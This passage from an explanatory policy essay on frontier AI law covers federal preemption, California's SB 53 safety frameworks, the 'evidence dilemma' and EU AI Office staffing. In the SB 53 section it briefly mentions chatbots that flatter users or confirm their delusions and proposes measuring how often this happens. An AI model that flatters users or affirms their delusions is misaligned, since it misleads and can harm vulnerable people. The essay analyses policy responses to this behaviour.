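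A clause like the one in *Riegel* could therefore preempt injury suits and state nuisance claims along with the frontier laws. If the federal law that replaced them covered only catastrophic risk, nobody would be left to deal with scattered or statistical harm. Anthropic's draft would have overridden some state laws. The company told critics that the wording was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite the draft. Congress could avoid this by preempting only state rules on testing and reporting catastrophic risks, and by stating that ordinary tort and consumer protection claims survive.

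### Whether the rules are premature

Critics of frontier AI laws argue that legislators do not yet know which rules work, and that bad ones will be hard to remove. In a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi describes this as one side of an "evidence dilemma". The other is that waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. Ziosi proposes making developers disclose what they know, giving officials the means to check it, and using the results to write better rules. Brookings makes a similar case for starting with transparency.

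This is a good answer for dangerous capabilities. Testing a model is much less burdensome than withholding it, and an agency would need the results if it ever had to prove a significant risk in court. The attack on Hugging Face also makes it hard to argue that the dangers are still imaginary.

SB 53 works less well for harms without an incident because it requires developers to collect evidence about single disasters. They could comply fully for ten years without producing any evidence on whether chatbots cause psychosis. California could fill this gap cheaply by requiring large developers to publish how often each model flatters users or confirms delusions on a common test. It could also let independent researchers compare the use of particular models with health records, under strict privacy rules.

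### Whether the rules reward paperwork

Another complaint is that these laws reward companies for writing documents. Under SB 53 each developer writes the framework it must follow, so a vague framework is safer than a precise one. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI faces legal trouble because it promised to publish particular assessments. A developer that had promised only to "consider" loss of control would have been harder to accuse. The candid developer in the earlier example similarly avoided a charge of deception by promising little.

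SB 53 limits this by listing topics that a framework must cover and by banning materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Published frameworks also let outsiders compare companies, and the Midas Project could not have made its accusation without a published framework. But the law sets no minimum level of safety, so a developer could comply by openly adopting a weak standard and following it exactly.

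European officials can demand access to a model and test it themselves, so they do not have to rely on the documents. Whether they test often enough will depend on staffing. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers began. It has sent questions to more than 30 companies, so it has roughly one person per company.
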